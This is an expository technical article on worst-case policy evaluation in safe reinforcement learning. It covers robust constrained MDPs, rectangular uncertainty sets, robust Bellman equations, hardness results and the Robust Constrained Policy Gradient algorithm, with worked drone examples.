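# Worst-case policy evaluation in safe reinforcement learning: methods, approximations and failures of improvement

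## Policies, constraints and uncertain dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements the agent must meet while earning it. A delivery vehicle, for example, must keep enough charge to get home. Engineers usually train such agents in a simulator, where failures do little harm, but a simulator only approximates the real machine and weather. Worst-case policy evaluation is one way to allow for this difference. It replaces the agent's score in the simulator with its lowest score over a set of plausible environments, and training then tries to raise that lowest score.

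Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from the training one. If, for instance, cold air drains the battery faster than the simulator predicts, the same behaviour that brought the drone home with a small reserve in training now drains the battery before the drone gets back.

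### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for the drone, its position and remaining charge), a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. It also has a transition kernel $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The kernel is also called the dynamics, and the simulator's kernel is the nominal model. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

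The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 10. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a drone that starts in state $s$. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum if the drone first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Both functions depend on the policy and the transition kernel.

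There is a second way to write the return, which matters a good deal for constraints. The visitation distribution records the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The return is then the sum of $d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$. For a known reward, it is linear in $d$ but not in the policy, because the probability of reaching a distant state involves products of many action probabilities.

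### How a policy improves by gradient steps

Most of the algorithms for large problems describe the policy by a vector of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the return. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gives that direction. In the normalised form of *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) it reads

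$$\nabla_\theta J_r=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. In words, the formula multiplies how often the policy visits a state, how strongly a change in the parameters moves the probability of each action there, and how much that action is worth.

A change in policy also changes which states the drone reaches, yet the formula contains no derivative of $d$. The proof starts from the value of a state, which is the average of its action values. The derivative of that value has two parts, one from the change in the action probabilities at that state and one from the derivative of the value at the next state, weighted by $\gamma P(s'|s,a)$. Repeating this step for later states leaves only terms of the first kind, each weighted by the discounted chance of reaching the state in question. The proof treats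 $P$ as constant throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this using trajectories, where the kernel's terms drop out on differentiation because the kernel does not depend on the policy's parameters. If the kernel changed with the policy, the product rule would add a further term, and one would have to show that it vanishes before using the formula.

### Constraints under a single kernel

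A constrained MDP adds a second signal $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $b$. The task is to maximise the reward return $J_r$ among policies whose constraint return $J_c$, the expected discounted sum of $c$, is at least $b$. Many papers instead set an upper limit on costs. Negating the cost and the limit converts one form into the other.

This requirement applies to an average, so individual flights may still fall short. In their survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) distinguish it from limits on the probability of a bad total and from limits that must hold at every step.

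The classical theory of these problems is in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) draws two results from it. It is enough to consider policies that look only at the current state, provided that they may randomise, and the whole problem is equivalent to a linear program over visitation distributions. The program is linear because a vector $d$ with no negative entries is a visitation distribution exactly when it balances the flow through every state:

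$$\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The time spent in $s'$ must equal what starts there plus what arrives. With $P$ fixed, these equations are linear in $d$, and their solutions form a convex set: the average of two visitation distributions is again one. The policy behind it is easy to recover, by dividing each $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state. (Averaging the action probabilities of the two policies state by state would in general give a different policy, with a different return.)

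In practice, algorithms rarely solve the linear program directly. They form the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi,P)+\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi,P)-b\big),$$

with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ that sets the weight of the constraint. Under a single kernel, both returns use the same visitation distribution, so their weighted sum is the return of one combined signal, $r+\lambda c$. For any given $\lambda$ the problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and every method for ordinary MDPs applies to it.

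For every $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at least as high as the best reward return in the constrained problem, because a policy that meets the constraint gets a bonus of zero or more. The lowest of these maxima over all $\lambda$ is the tightest such bound, and the duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best reward return. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero, a property known as strong duality, if the signals are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds every threshold (Slater's condition). Their proof averages the visitation distributions of the best policy for a lax threshold and the best policy for a strict one. The resulting policy has exactly the average of their reward returns and meets at least the average of the two thresholds. The best reward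 return is therefore a concave function of the threshold, which together with Slater's condition implies that the gap is zero. For finite problems, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out a shorter proof, which uses the fact that the problem is a linear program and linear programs have no duality gap.

A drone with one state and two actions illustrates the role of the multiplier $\lambda$. At each step, flying fast gives 1 unit of reward and no charge, while flying slowly gives no reward and 1 unit of charge. The constraint requires an average charge of at least 0.4 per step, so the best policy flies fast 60% of the time and has an average reward of 0.6. Always flying fast maximises the Lagrangian when $\lambda<1$, and always flying slowly maximises it when $\lambda>1$. The maximum is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals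 the best policy's reward of 0.6, so there is no duality gap. However, every mixture of the two actions also gives a Lagrangian of 0.6 at $\lambda=1$, including mixtures that violate the constraint, so an algorithm that has found the optimal value must still find the optimal policy.

### A set of kernels instead of one

All of this assumes that $P$ is known. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often estimated inaccurately. Their paper and Iyengar's (2005), which had circulated as the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), are the usual starting point for the robust MDP. In his lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, however, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the idea to Satia and Lave in 1973.

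A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, often all kernels within some distance of the nominal model. The robust return of a policy is its lowest return over the set, $\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_r(\pi,P)$, and a kernel that attains the minimum is a worst-case kernel. Iyengar describes this as a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the kernel. The adversary is only a way to describe the minimization. The resulting guarantee depends on the set. If the set contains the true kernel with 95% probability, the robust return is a lower bound on the real return with at least that probability.

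In a robust MDP, the agent observes the true state, and only the transition dynamics are uncertain. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao et al., 2026) studies a different problem, in which an attacker shifts the observed state within a small distance of the true one.

With a constraint added, the problem becomes a robust constrained MDP (RCMDP):

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_c(\pi,P)\ge b.$$

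A policy that satisfies the condition is called robustly feasible because it meets the constraint under every kernel in the set. Each of the two minima has its own worst-case kernel.

### What the adversary may combine

How pessimistic the robust return is depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. Consider a drone with two states, base and field, and two actions, a direct route and a detour. Each step at base adds 1 to the constraint signal, because the drone recharges there, and each step in the field adds 1 to the reward, because it delivers parcels there. The drone starts at base and the discount factor is 0.9. Two days of test flights have produced two candidate kernels, A and B, with these probabilities that the drone is in the field at the next step:

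| Kernel | Base, direct | Base, detour | Field, direct | Field, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the uncertainty set contains only A and B, the adversary must take one whole row. An s-rectangular set allows a separate choice for each state, so that the two base entries may come from A and the two field entries from B, but both actions in a state must still come from the same day. An (s,a)-rectangular set removes that tie as well, and each of the four entries may come from either row. The lowest constraint return of two policies then works out as follows:

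| Set | Kernels | Always direct | Direct half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2 | 4.13 | 5.40 |
| s-rectangular | 4 | 2.97 | 5.40 |
| (s,a)-rectangular | 16 | 2.97 | 4.45 |

With a threshold of 4, the policy that always flies direct meets the constraint under both kernels from the test flights but fails under either rectangular set. In these sets, the adversary combines A's frequent departures from base with B's long stays in the field, a combination that did not occur on either day. Iyengar, who took the term rectangularity from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider, called it a kind of independence assumption and warned that it is not always appropriate.

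Rectangularity is worth assuming because it makes the worst case easier to compute. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, even a convex one, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Under rectangularity, the adversary can minimise state by state, and the search for a worst-case kernel becomes an MDP with the adversary as decision-maker. Rectangularity also simplifies the best policy. When reward is the only concern and the set is closed, an (s,a)-rectangular problem always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state. If the set is also convex, an s-rectangular problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomise.

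The drone example also shows why methods for a single kernel cannot be applied directly to an uncertainty set. In the s-rectangular set, the choice at base that is worst for the constraint is A if the policy flies direct more than half the time, and B if it does so less than half the time. The worst-case kernel therefore changes with the policy, but the derivation of the policy gradient theorem assumes a fixed kernel.

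The worst kernel for the constraint is also not the worst for the reward. The constraint return falls when the drone stays in the field, and the reward return falls when it stays at base. For the policy that always flies direct, the worst kernel for the reward is the opposite combination, B at base and A in the field, and gives a robust reward return of 4.22. This and the robust constraint return of 2.97 add up to 7.19, whereas under any single kernel the two returns add up to 10, because every step gives exactly 1 in either reward or constraint signal. The sum of two robust returns is not the robust return of the combined signal, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the Lagrangian no longer describes an ordinary MDP, or even an ordinary robust one. The averaging argument behind strong duality is also in doubt, since the flow equations contain $P$ and each policy now has its own worst-case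 $P$. Wang and colleagues constructed a robust MDP whose worst-case visitation distributions do not form a convex set.

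## How the worst-case return of a policy is computed

The robust return is a minimum over an uncertainty set that usually contains infinitely many kernels. If the set is rectangular, an algorithm can solve one small minimisation for each state-action pair, and repeat this until the values converge, instead of searching through whole kernels. A two-state example that can be solved by hand shows what such an algorithm has to find.

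### A two-state example

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs an MDP with states $s_0$ and $s_1$ and actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. In $s_0$, action $a_0$ always stays, while $a_1$ stays with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to $s_1$. From $s_1$, both actions lead back to $s_0$. Each step in $s_0$ gives a reward of 1, and each step in $s_1$ adds 1 to the constraint signal, so the reward favours staying in $s_0$ and the constraint favours leaving. The agent starts in $s_0$, and the discount factor is 0.5. The simulator uses $p=0.5$, but the true value may lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

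For the policy that always takes $a_1$, the value of $s_0$ is $1+0.5\,[\,pV(s_0)+(1-p)V(s_1)\,]$, and the value of $s_1$ is $0.5\,V(s_0)$. Solving these two equations, and the matching pair for the constraint signal, gives

$$J_r=\frac{4}{3-p},\qquad J_c=\frac{2(1-p)}{3-p}.$$

| $p$ | Reward return | Constraint return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16/11 (1.45) | 6/11 (0.55) |
| 0.5 (nominal) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
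| 0.75 | 16/9 (1.78) | 2/9 (0.22) |

The robust reward return is therefore 16/11, at $p=0.25$, and the robust constraint return is 2/9, at $p=0.75$. As with the drone, the reward and the constraint have different worst cases, so each needs its own evaluation.

Suppose the constraint return must be at least 0.3. In the simulator, always taking $a_1$ gives 0.4, and taking it about 71% of the time is just enough to meet the threshold. But no policy meets it over the whole uncertainty set. At $p=0.75$, the agent leaves $s_0$ with probability at most 0.25 per step. Always taking $a_1$ reaches that maximum, so no policy gets a constraint return above 2/9 under this kernel. An engineer who tested only in the simulator would therefore approve a policy even though none is robustly feasible.

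### The robust Bellman equation

With a single unknown number, a formula is enough. For larger problems, Grand-Clément works with the adversary's MDP, in which an "action" at state $s$ is a choice of next-state distributions for that state. Under any fixed kernel, the value of a state is the average over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The adversary wants this number to be as low as possible. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each term of the average depends only on the distribution for its own action, so the adversary can minimise the terms separately:

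$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows for $(s,a)$. This is the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy. With an s-rectangular set, the minimum stays outside the sum over actions because the adversary must choose the distributions for all actions in a state together.

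To solve the equation, an algorithm starts from any guess $v$, computes the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the next guess. The guesses converge because each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. If two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, their expected values under any distribution $q$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the minima over $q$ do too. Averaging over actions cannot increase the difference, and the discount factor reduces it to at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The equation can therefore have only one solution, and after $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error.

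It remains to show that the solution, $V$, is the robust value. Let $P$ be any kernel in the set. Because $V$ comes from a minimum, one round of ordinary evaluation under $P$ cannot lower it. Further rounds cannot lower it either, and they converge to the policy's value under $P$, so $V$ is no higher than the policy's value under any kernel in the set. Combining the minimising distributions, one for each state-action pair, gives a kernel under which the policy's value is exactly $V$. This kernel belongs to the set because the set is rectangular, and this is the only step that needs rectangularity. The same kernel is the worst case for every starting state.

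In the two-state example, starting from zero, the estimates of $V(s_0)$ are 1, 1.125, 1.328 and 1.377, and they converge to 16/11, or about 1.455. An algorithm that stops early gets an approximate worst-case kernel as well as approximate values. Grand-Clément proves that if the values are within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, the kernel that attains the minima gives values within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the worst case. This bound grows from $2\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.5$ to $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so long horizons require much more precise values.

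Another method alternates between finding the minimising distributions for the current values and solving exactly for the values under the resulting kernel. In the example, one round is enough. The nominal values are 1.6 and 0.8, so the adversary prefers $s_1$ and sets $p=0.25$. Solving under that kernel gives 16/11.

### The inner minimum for four kinds of set

Each round of this calculation requires one minimisation for every state-action pair, over distributions on all states. Running a general-purpose solver for each one would be slow, but for several common uncertainty sets a formula gives the minimum. Below, $\mathbb{E}_0[V]$ is the expected value of the next state under the nominal model.

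A contamination set assumes that the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$ and any distribution at all with probability $R$. The adversary puts all of the free probability on the state with the lowest value, so the minimum is $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_0[V]+R\min_{s'}V(s')$. This minimum takes little computation, but the set is crude. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) shows that a robust MDP with such a set is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. Because $\min V$ does not depend on the state or action, its term shifts all values equally if $R$ is also the same everywhere, which leaves ordinary evaluation with discount $\gamma(1-R)$. Choosing this set therefore has the effect of making the agent more short-sighted. The set also lets the adversary move a drone from its charging dock to the worst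 state on the map in one step, even if no real drone could make that move.

A $p$-norm ball contains distributions of the form $P_0+u$, where $P_0$ is the nominal distribution, the entries of $u$ sum to zero and $\lVert u\rVert_p\le\beta$. (This $p$ is the order of the norm, not the probability in the example.) Because $u$ sums to zero, subtracting a constant $\omega$ from all values does not change $\sum_{s'} u(s')V(s')$. Hölder's inequality then limits how far the adversary can lower the expectation, and the best choice of $\omega$ makes the limit exact:

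$$\min_u \sum_{s'}\big(P_0(s')+u(s')\big)V(s')=\mathbb{E}_0[V]-\beta\min_\omega\lVert V-\omega\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The penalty measures how spread out the values are. For the 2-norm it is $\beta$ times the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean, and for the 1-norm it is $\beta$ times half the gap between the highest and lowest values. If all states have the same value, errors in the dynamics do no harm and the penalty is zero. The formula allows $P_0+u$ to have negative entries. When the nominal model gives some next states zero probability, as any deterministic simulator does, the adversary can choose vectors that are not probability distributions, and the result can be lower than the true worst case.

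A KL ball contains the distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one, $\sum q\log(q/P_0)$, is at most $\sigma$. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give a dual form for a whole family of such divergences, which turns the search over distributions into a search over two numbers. For the KL divergence one of the two has an explicit solution, which leaves

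$$\min_q \mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{-V(s')/\eta}\big]-\eta\sigma\Big\}.$$

This is a search over the single number $\eta$, however many states there are. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\eta}$ and rescales, which shifts probability toward states with low value. A next state with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero. The adversary therefore cannot add transitions, so the set gives no protection against a failure that the simulator leaves out.

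Uncertainty sets based on an integral probability metric suit problems with too many states for a table. The metric measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in expectation for any function in a chosen class. Suppose the algorithm represents values as $V_w(s)=\psi(s)^\top w$, a weighted sum of state features, the first of which is constant. Let the class contain all weighted sums of the other features whose weight vector has length at most 1. If the adversary can choose only distributions within $\beta$ of the nominal distribution, it can lower the expected value by at most $\beta\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert$, where $w_{2:d}$ omits the first weight. The constant feature drops out because both distributions sum to 1. The bound is exact if some distribution in the set shifts the expected features by the full $\beta$ in the worst direction. In that case, computing the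 worst-case reduction requires only the length of $w_{2:d}$.

With two possible next states, all four formulas can describe the same interval for the probability of staying in $s_0$. Each formula then gives a smallest expected next value of 10/11 at the pair $(s_0,a_1)$, using the robust values 16/11 and 8/11, compared with 12/11 under the nominal model.

| Set | Smallest expected next value | Setting that allows 0.25 to 0.75 |
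|---|---|---|
| Contamination | $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_0[V]+R\min V$ | $R=0.5$ |
| 2-norm ball | $\mathbb{E}_0[V]-\beta\,\lVert V-\bar V\rVert_2$ | $\beta\approx0.354$ |
| KL ball | $\max_{\eta}\{-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_0[e^{-V/\eta}]-\eta\sigma\}$ | $\sigma\approx0.131$ |
| Integral probability metric | $\mathbb{E}_0[V]-\beta\,\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert$ | $\beta=0.25$ |

With three or more next states, the sets have different shapes, and the designer chooses between them by deciding which errors are plausible.

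### Learning the robust value from simulator samples

These formulas still contain the nominal expectation, but many simulators do not provide the nominal probabilities as a table, so the program can only run the simulator and observe what happens. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from such runs. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves its estimate of $V(s)$ a small way towards the target $r+\gamma V(s')$. Over many steps, the errors in individual targets average out.

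For three of the four sets, the robust version only has to change the target. With an integral probability metric, the update that Ma and colleagues use, taken from earlier work by Zhou and co-workers, is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\psi(s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_w(s')-\gamma\beta\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert-V_w(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The penalty depends on the current weights and not on the unknown kernel, so the average target over nominal samples is exactly the robust one. In the two-state example the simulator goes to $s_0$ half the time, with a target of 18/11, and to $s_1$ half the time, with a target of 14/11. The average is 16/11, the value under $p=0.25$, although the simulator never ran with $p=0.25$. The corrections for $p$-norm balls and contamination sets work in the same way. For a $p$-norm ball, Ma and colleagues put the cost of estimating the robust action values to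 within $\varepsilon$ at the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

KL balls are harder, because the logarithm sits outside the expectation. If a program puts a single sampled next state into the formula, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, the best $\eta$ shrinks to zero, and the target is just $V(s')$. The uncertainty has disappeared. One remedy is to draw many next states from the same pair, which requires a simulator that can return to any state on demand. The other is to go back to the dual form with two numbers:

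$$\max_{\eta>0,\,\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_0\Big[\nu-\eta\sigma-\eta\,e^{(\nu-V(s'))/\eta-1}\Big].$$

The whole expression here is a plain average, so single-sample estimates are unbiased for any given $\eta$ and $\nu$. Ghosh and colleagues learn $\eta$ and $\nu$ as functions of the state and action by minimising a single loss over all the data, which avoids a separate search for every state-action pair. This adds another source of error, because the fitted functions may not be able to represent the best $\eta$ and $\nu$ everywhere.

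Sampling from the nominal model limits how well any formula can estimate the worst-case return. Ghosh and colleagues point out that transitions that matter in the worst case may be rare or absent under nominal dynamics. For example, a drone may almost never enter a certain gust zone in the simulator but enter it often under the worst-case kernel. The robust value then depends heavily on the value of a state for which there is hardly any data.

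Many convergence theorems for policy updates assume a robust policy evaluator, a black box that returns the worst-case values of any policy. Ma and colleagues, for instance, assume that the action values are accurate to within a fixed error for every state, action and signal. How realistic this assumption is depends on the uncertainty set and on how well the simulator covers the states that matter.

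### Gradient steps on the kernel

For a set without a convenient formula, an algorithm can instead improve the kernel directly, in the way that policy gradient methods improve a policy. The derivative of the return with respect to one transition probability is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P(s'|s,a)}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d(s,a)\,V(s').$$

The derivative of the return with respect to a transition probability is large when the policy often uses the state-action pair $(s,a)$ and the next state is valuable. The algorithm takes a step that lowers the return, then projects the result onto the uncertainty set by moving it to the nearest kernel in the set. In the two-state example, the derivative of the reward return with respect to $p$ is 0.64 at the nominal model. A step of size 0.1 lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.436, and later steps lower it to the boundary at 0.25.

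The return is not a convex function of the kernel, so in general such steps might stop at a kernel that is only locally the worst. This cannot happen if the set is convex and s-rectangular and the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Suppose no small step within the set lowers the return. Since the set is rectangular, the adversary can change the distributions at one state alone, so the current distributions must already minimise the expected next value at every state the agent visits. This is the robust Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the kernel attains the worst-case return. The condition on starting states matters because the derivative is zero wherever $d(s,a)$ is zero. If the current kernel never leads to some dangerous region, the steps do not worsen the transitions inside it, and changing the kernel to lead the agent there may then not lower the return.

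Wang, Ho and Petrik use projected gradient steps of this kind as the inner loop of a method that also updates the policy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace the projection with a mirror step in a follow-up, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The mirror step measures distance in a way that suits probabilities better. They report that for s-rectangular sets the error falls by a constant factor per step, a rate comparable to that of repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. They use gradients mainly to handle larger problems. A program can describe the kernel with a modest number of parameters and adjust those, whereas a table of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states.

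### Sets without rectangularity

Without rectangularity, evaluation can be NP-hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved a strong form of this in 2013, which holds even when the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. So unless P = NP, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states, no algorithm can compute the worst-case value to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

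Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Goh and co-authors, that shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state with a single action, so there is no policy to choose. The agent starts in town $s_0$ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of moving into each town add up to 1, as those of moving out already do.

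The adversary lowers the return by keeping the agent away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. The condition on arrivals means that, in the long run, the agent spends equal time in all the towns it can reach, so it returns to $s_0$ after at most $n$ steps on average. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if the agent always comes back after exactly $n$ steps. Such a kernel exists only if the network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, so a program that could compute the worst-case return would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The condition on arrivals breaks rectangularity because it ties the choice at one town to the choices at all the others.

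Evaluation can be tractable for particular non-rectangular sets, even though it is hard for the general class. If the set contains just two kernels, evaluation means solving two systems of linear equations and taking the worse result, although finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard (Li, 2025, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*). *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) claims a more useful exception for sets that limit the $L_p$ norm of the kernel's deviation from the nominal model without treating states separately. The paper derives a dual form for this problem and evaluation algorithms based on it. This is consistent with the 2013 theorem because the hard cases need elaborate constraints, such as the missing roads and the arrival totals above, which a single limit on a norm cannot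 express.

Another exception shows how fine the line is. In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few shared distributions, and the adversary chooses the shared ones. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, Grand-Clément shows that evaluation is as easy as for an (s,a)-rectangular set. If the reward also depends on the next state, evaluation is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution. (He credits ChatGPT with finding that proof.)

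When none of these exceptions applies, the remaining methods are approximate. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* adds random noise to gradient steps on the kernel so that the search can escape kernels that are only locally the worst. The hardness theorem means that such a search cannot be both fast and reliable on every problem.

### One kernel fixed in advance, or a new one at each step

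All of the above uses the static formulation, in which the adversary picks one kernel before the agent starts and keeps it. In the dynamic formulation, the adversary may pick a different kernel from the set at each step, depending on what has happened so far. A battery that has aged more than the engineers assumed is a static error, while changing wind is closer to a dynamic one.

For a rectangular set and a policy that looks only at the current state, the two formulations give the same worst-case return, because the adversary is solving an MDP and gains nothing by changing its choice at a state between visits. For other sets, the result depends on how much the adversary sees. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary who sees the current state before choosing can lower the return exactly as much as a static adversary who chooses from the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. If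 the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the original.

For the drone that always flies direct, an adversary who can switch between the two test days lowers the robust constraint return from 4.13 to 2.97, the same value as under the s-rectangular set. The dynamic problem, in which the adversary can react, is easier to compute than the static one because it has Bellman equations for any compact set. As Li observes, this is because letting the adversary react amounts to making the set rectangular.

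An adversary who chooses the transition kernel before seeing the current state can still lower the return by switching kernels over time. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 for each step on which the state does not change. One kernel always leads to the first state and the other always leads to the second, and the adversary may use either kernel or a mixture of them. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of 0.875. If the adversary instead alternates between the two kernels so that the state changes at every step, the return is zero.

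An agent with memory can also learn about a static error from what it observes. In another of his examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a rewarding state and the other to a worthless one, and the adversary decides which is which. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin every time, which gives a worst-case return of 1/3 for a discount factor of 0.5. A policy that tosses a coin once, sees the outcome and then sticks to the action that works gets 5/12. If the adversary can swap the actions at every visit, memory doesn't help and the best possible return is again 1/3. Planning for a dynamic adversary when the real error is fixed therefore gives up the benefit of learning from experience.

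### How size and shape lead to over-caution

A robust return can be low because the policy is dangerous or because the uncertainty set is too large. In the two-state example, whether any policy is robustly feasible depends only on the upper limit for $p$. Always taking $a_1$ has a robust constraint return of 0.33 when the limit is 0.6, which meets the threshold of 0.3, but 0.298 when the limit is 0.65, which does not. The policy meets the threshold for limits up to 11/17, or about 0.647. If the true value of $p$ is 0.5, the policy is safe, and its failure under the larger set is a false alarm.

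More data can remove such an alarm. Suppose the range comes from trials in which action $a_1$ stayed in $s_0$ half the time. By the usual approximation, 16 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.75, and about 45 trials bring the upper end below 0.647. Larger problems need more data for each state-action pair. If the intervals for 1,000 pairs must all hold at once with 95% confidence, a standard correction makes each interval about twice as wide, and returning to the original width takes about four times as much data.

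Rectangularity also makes the robust return more conservative, because the worst-case kernel takes its worst value in every state at once. If the estimation errors at different pairs are independent, some will be harmful and others helpful, and it is extremely unlikely that all 1,000 are as harmful as their intervals allow. The robust return is nevertheless computed as if they were. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the (s,a)-rectangular assumption overly restrictive and say that it often leads to conservative policies. They therefore work with s-rectangular sets, though they add that these can also be restrictive in large problems.

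A smaller uncertainty set does not always give a policy a higher robust return. An r-rectangular set can be much smaller than the (s,a)-rectangular set built from the same distributions, since the adversary chooses only a few shared distributions. But when rewards depend only on the current state and action, every policy that depends only on the current state has the same robust return under both sets. This is because the adversary can make each shared distribution as bad as possible, which is the worst choice for every state-action pair at once.

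The alternative is to give up rectangularity, but this also means giving up the simple calculation. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal return for every reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set, together with all mixtures of its kernels, is s-rectangular. A designer who wants to exclude implausible combinations of errors must therefore use a method designed for that particular set or accept an approximation.

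## Robust Constrained Policy Gradient: a worst-case estimate in an ordinary policy update

The simplest way to use an estimate of a policy's worst-case return is to substitute it for the ordinary return in an existing training method. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) does this for constrained problems. Its algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Gradient (RCPG), is a plain policy gradient method with a worst-case choice of each next state and a multiplier for the constraint.

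### RCPG step by step

The paper minimises costs and sets a budget for the constraint cost. With the signs turned round so that more is better, one round of training goes like this:

1. The program draws an action from the current policy. It records the reward, the constraint signal and the vector $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the direction in which to change the parameters to make this action more likely.
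2. Among the next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows for this state and action, it finds the one with the lowest expected value.
3. It draws the next state from that distribution and goes back to step 1, until the trajectory ends.
4. Working backwards from the end, it adds up the discounted reward $G_t$ and the discounted constraint signal $H_t$ collected from each step onwards.
5. It adds $\zeta_2\,(G_t+\lambda H_t)$ times the recorded vector to the policy parameters, where $\zeta_2$ is a step size.
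6. It lowers the multiplier $\lambda$ by $\zeta_1(H-b)$, where $H$ is the constraint return of the trajectory. If the constraint return falls short of the threshold $b$, the multiplier therefore rises.

The step size $\zeta_1$ shrinks faster than $\zeta_2$, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes much.

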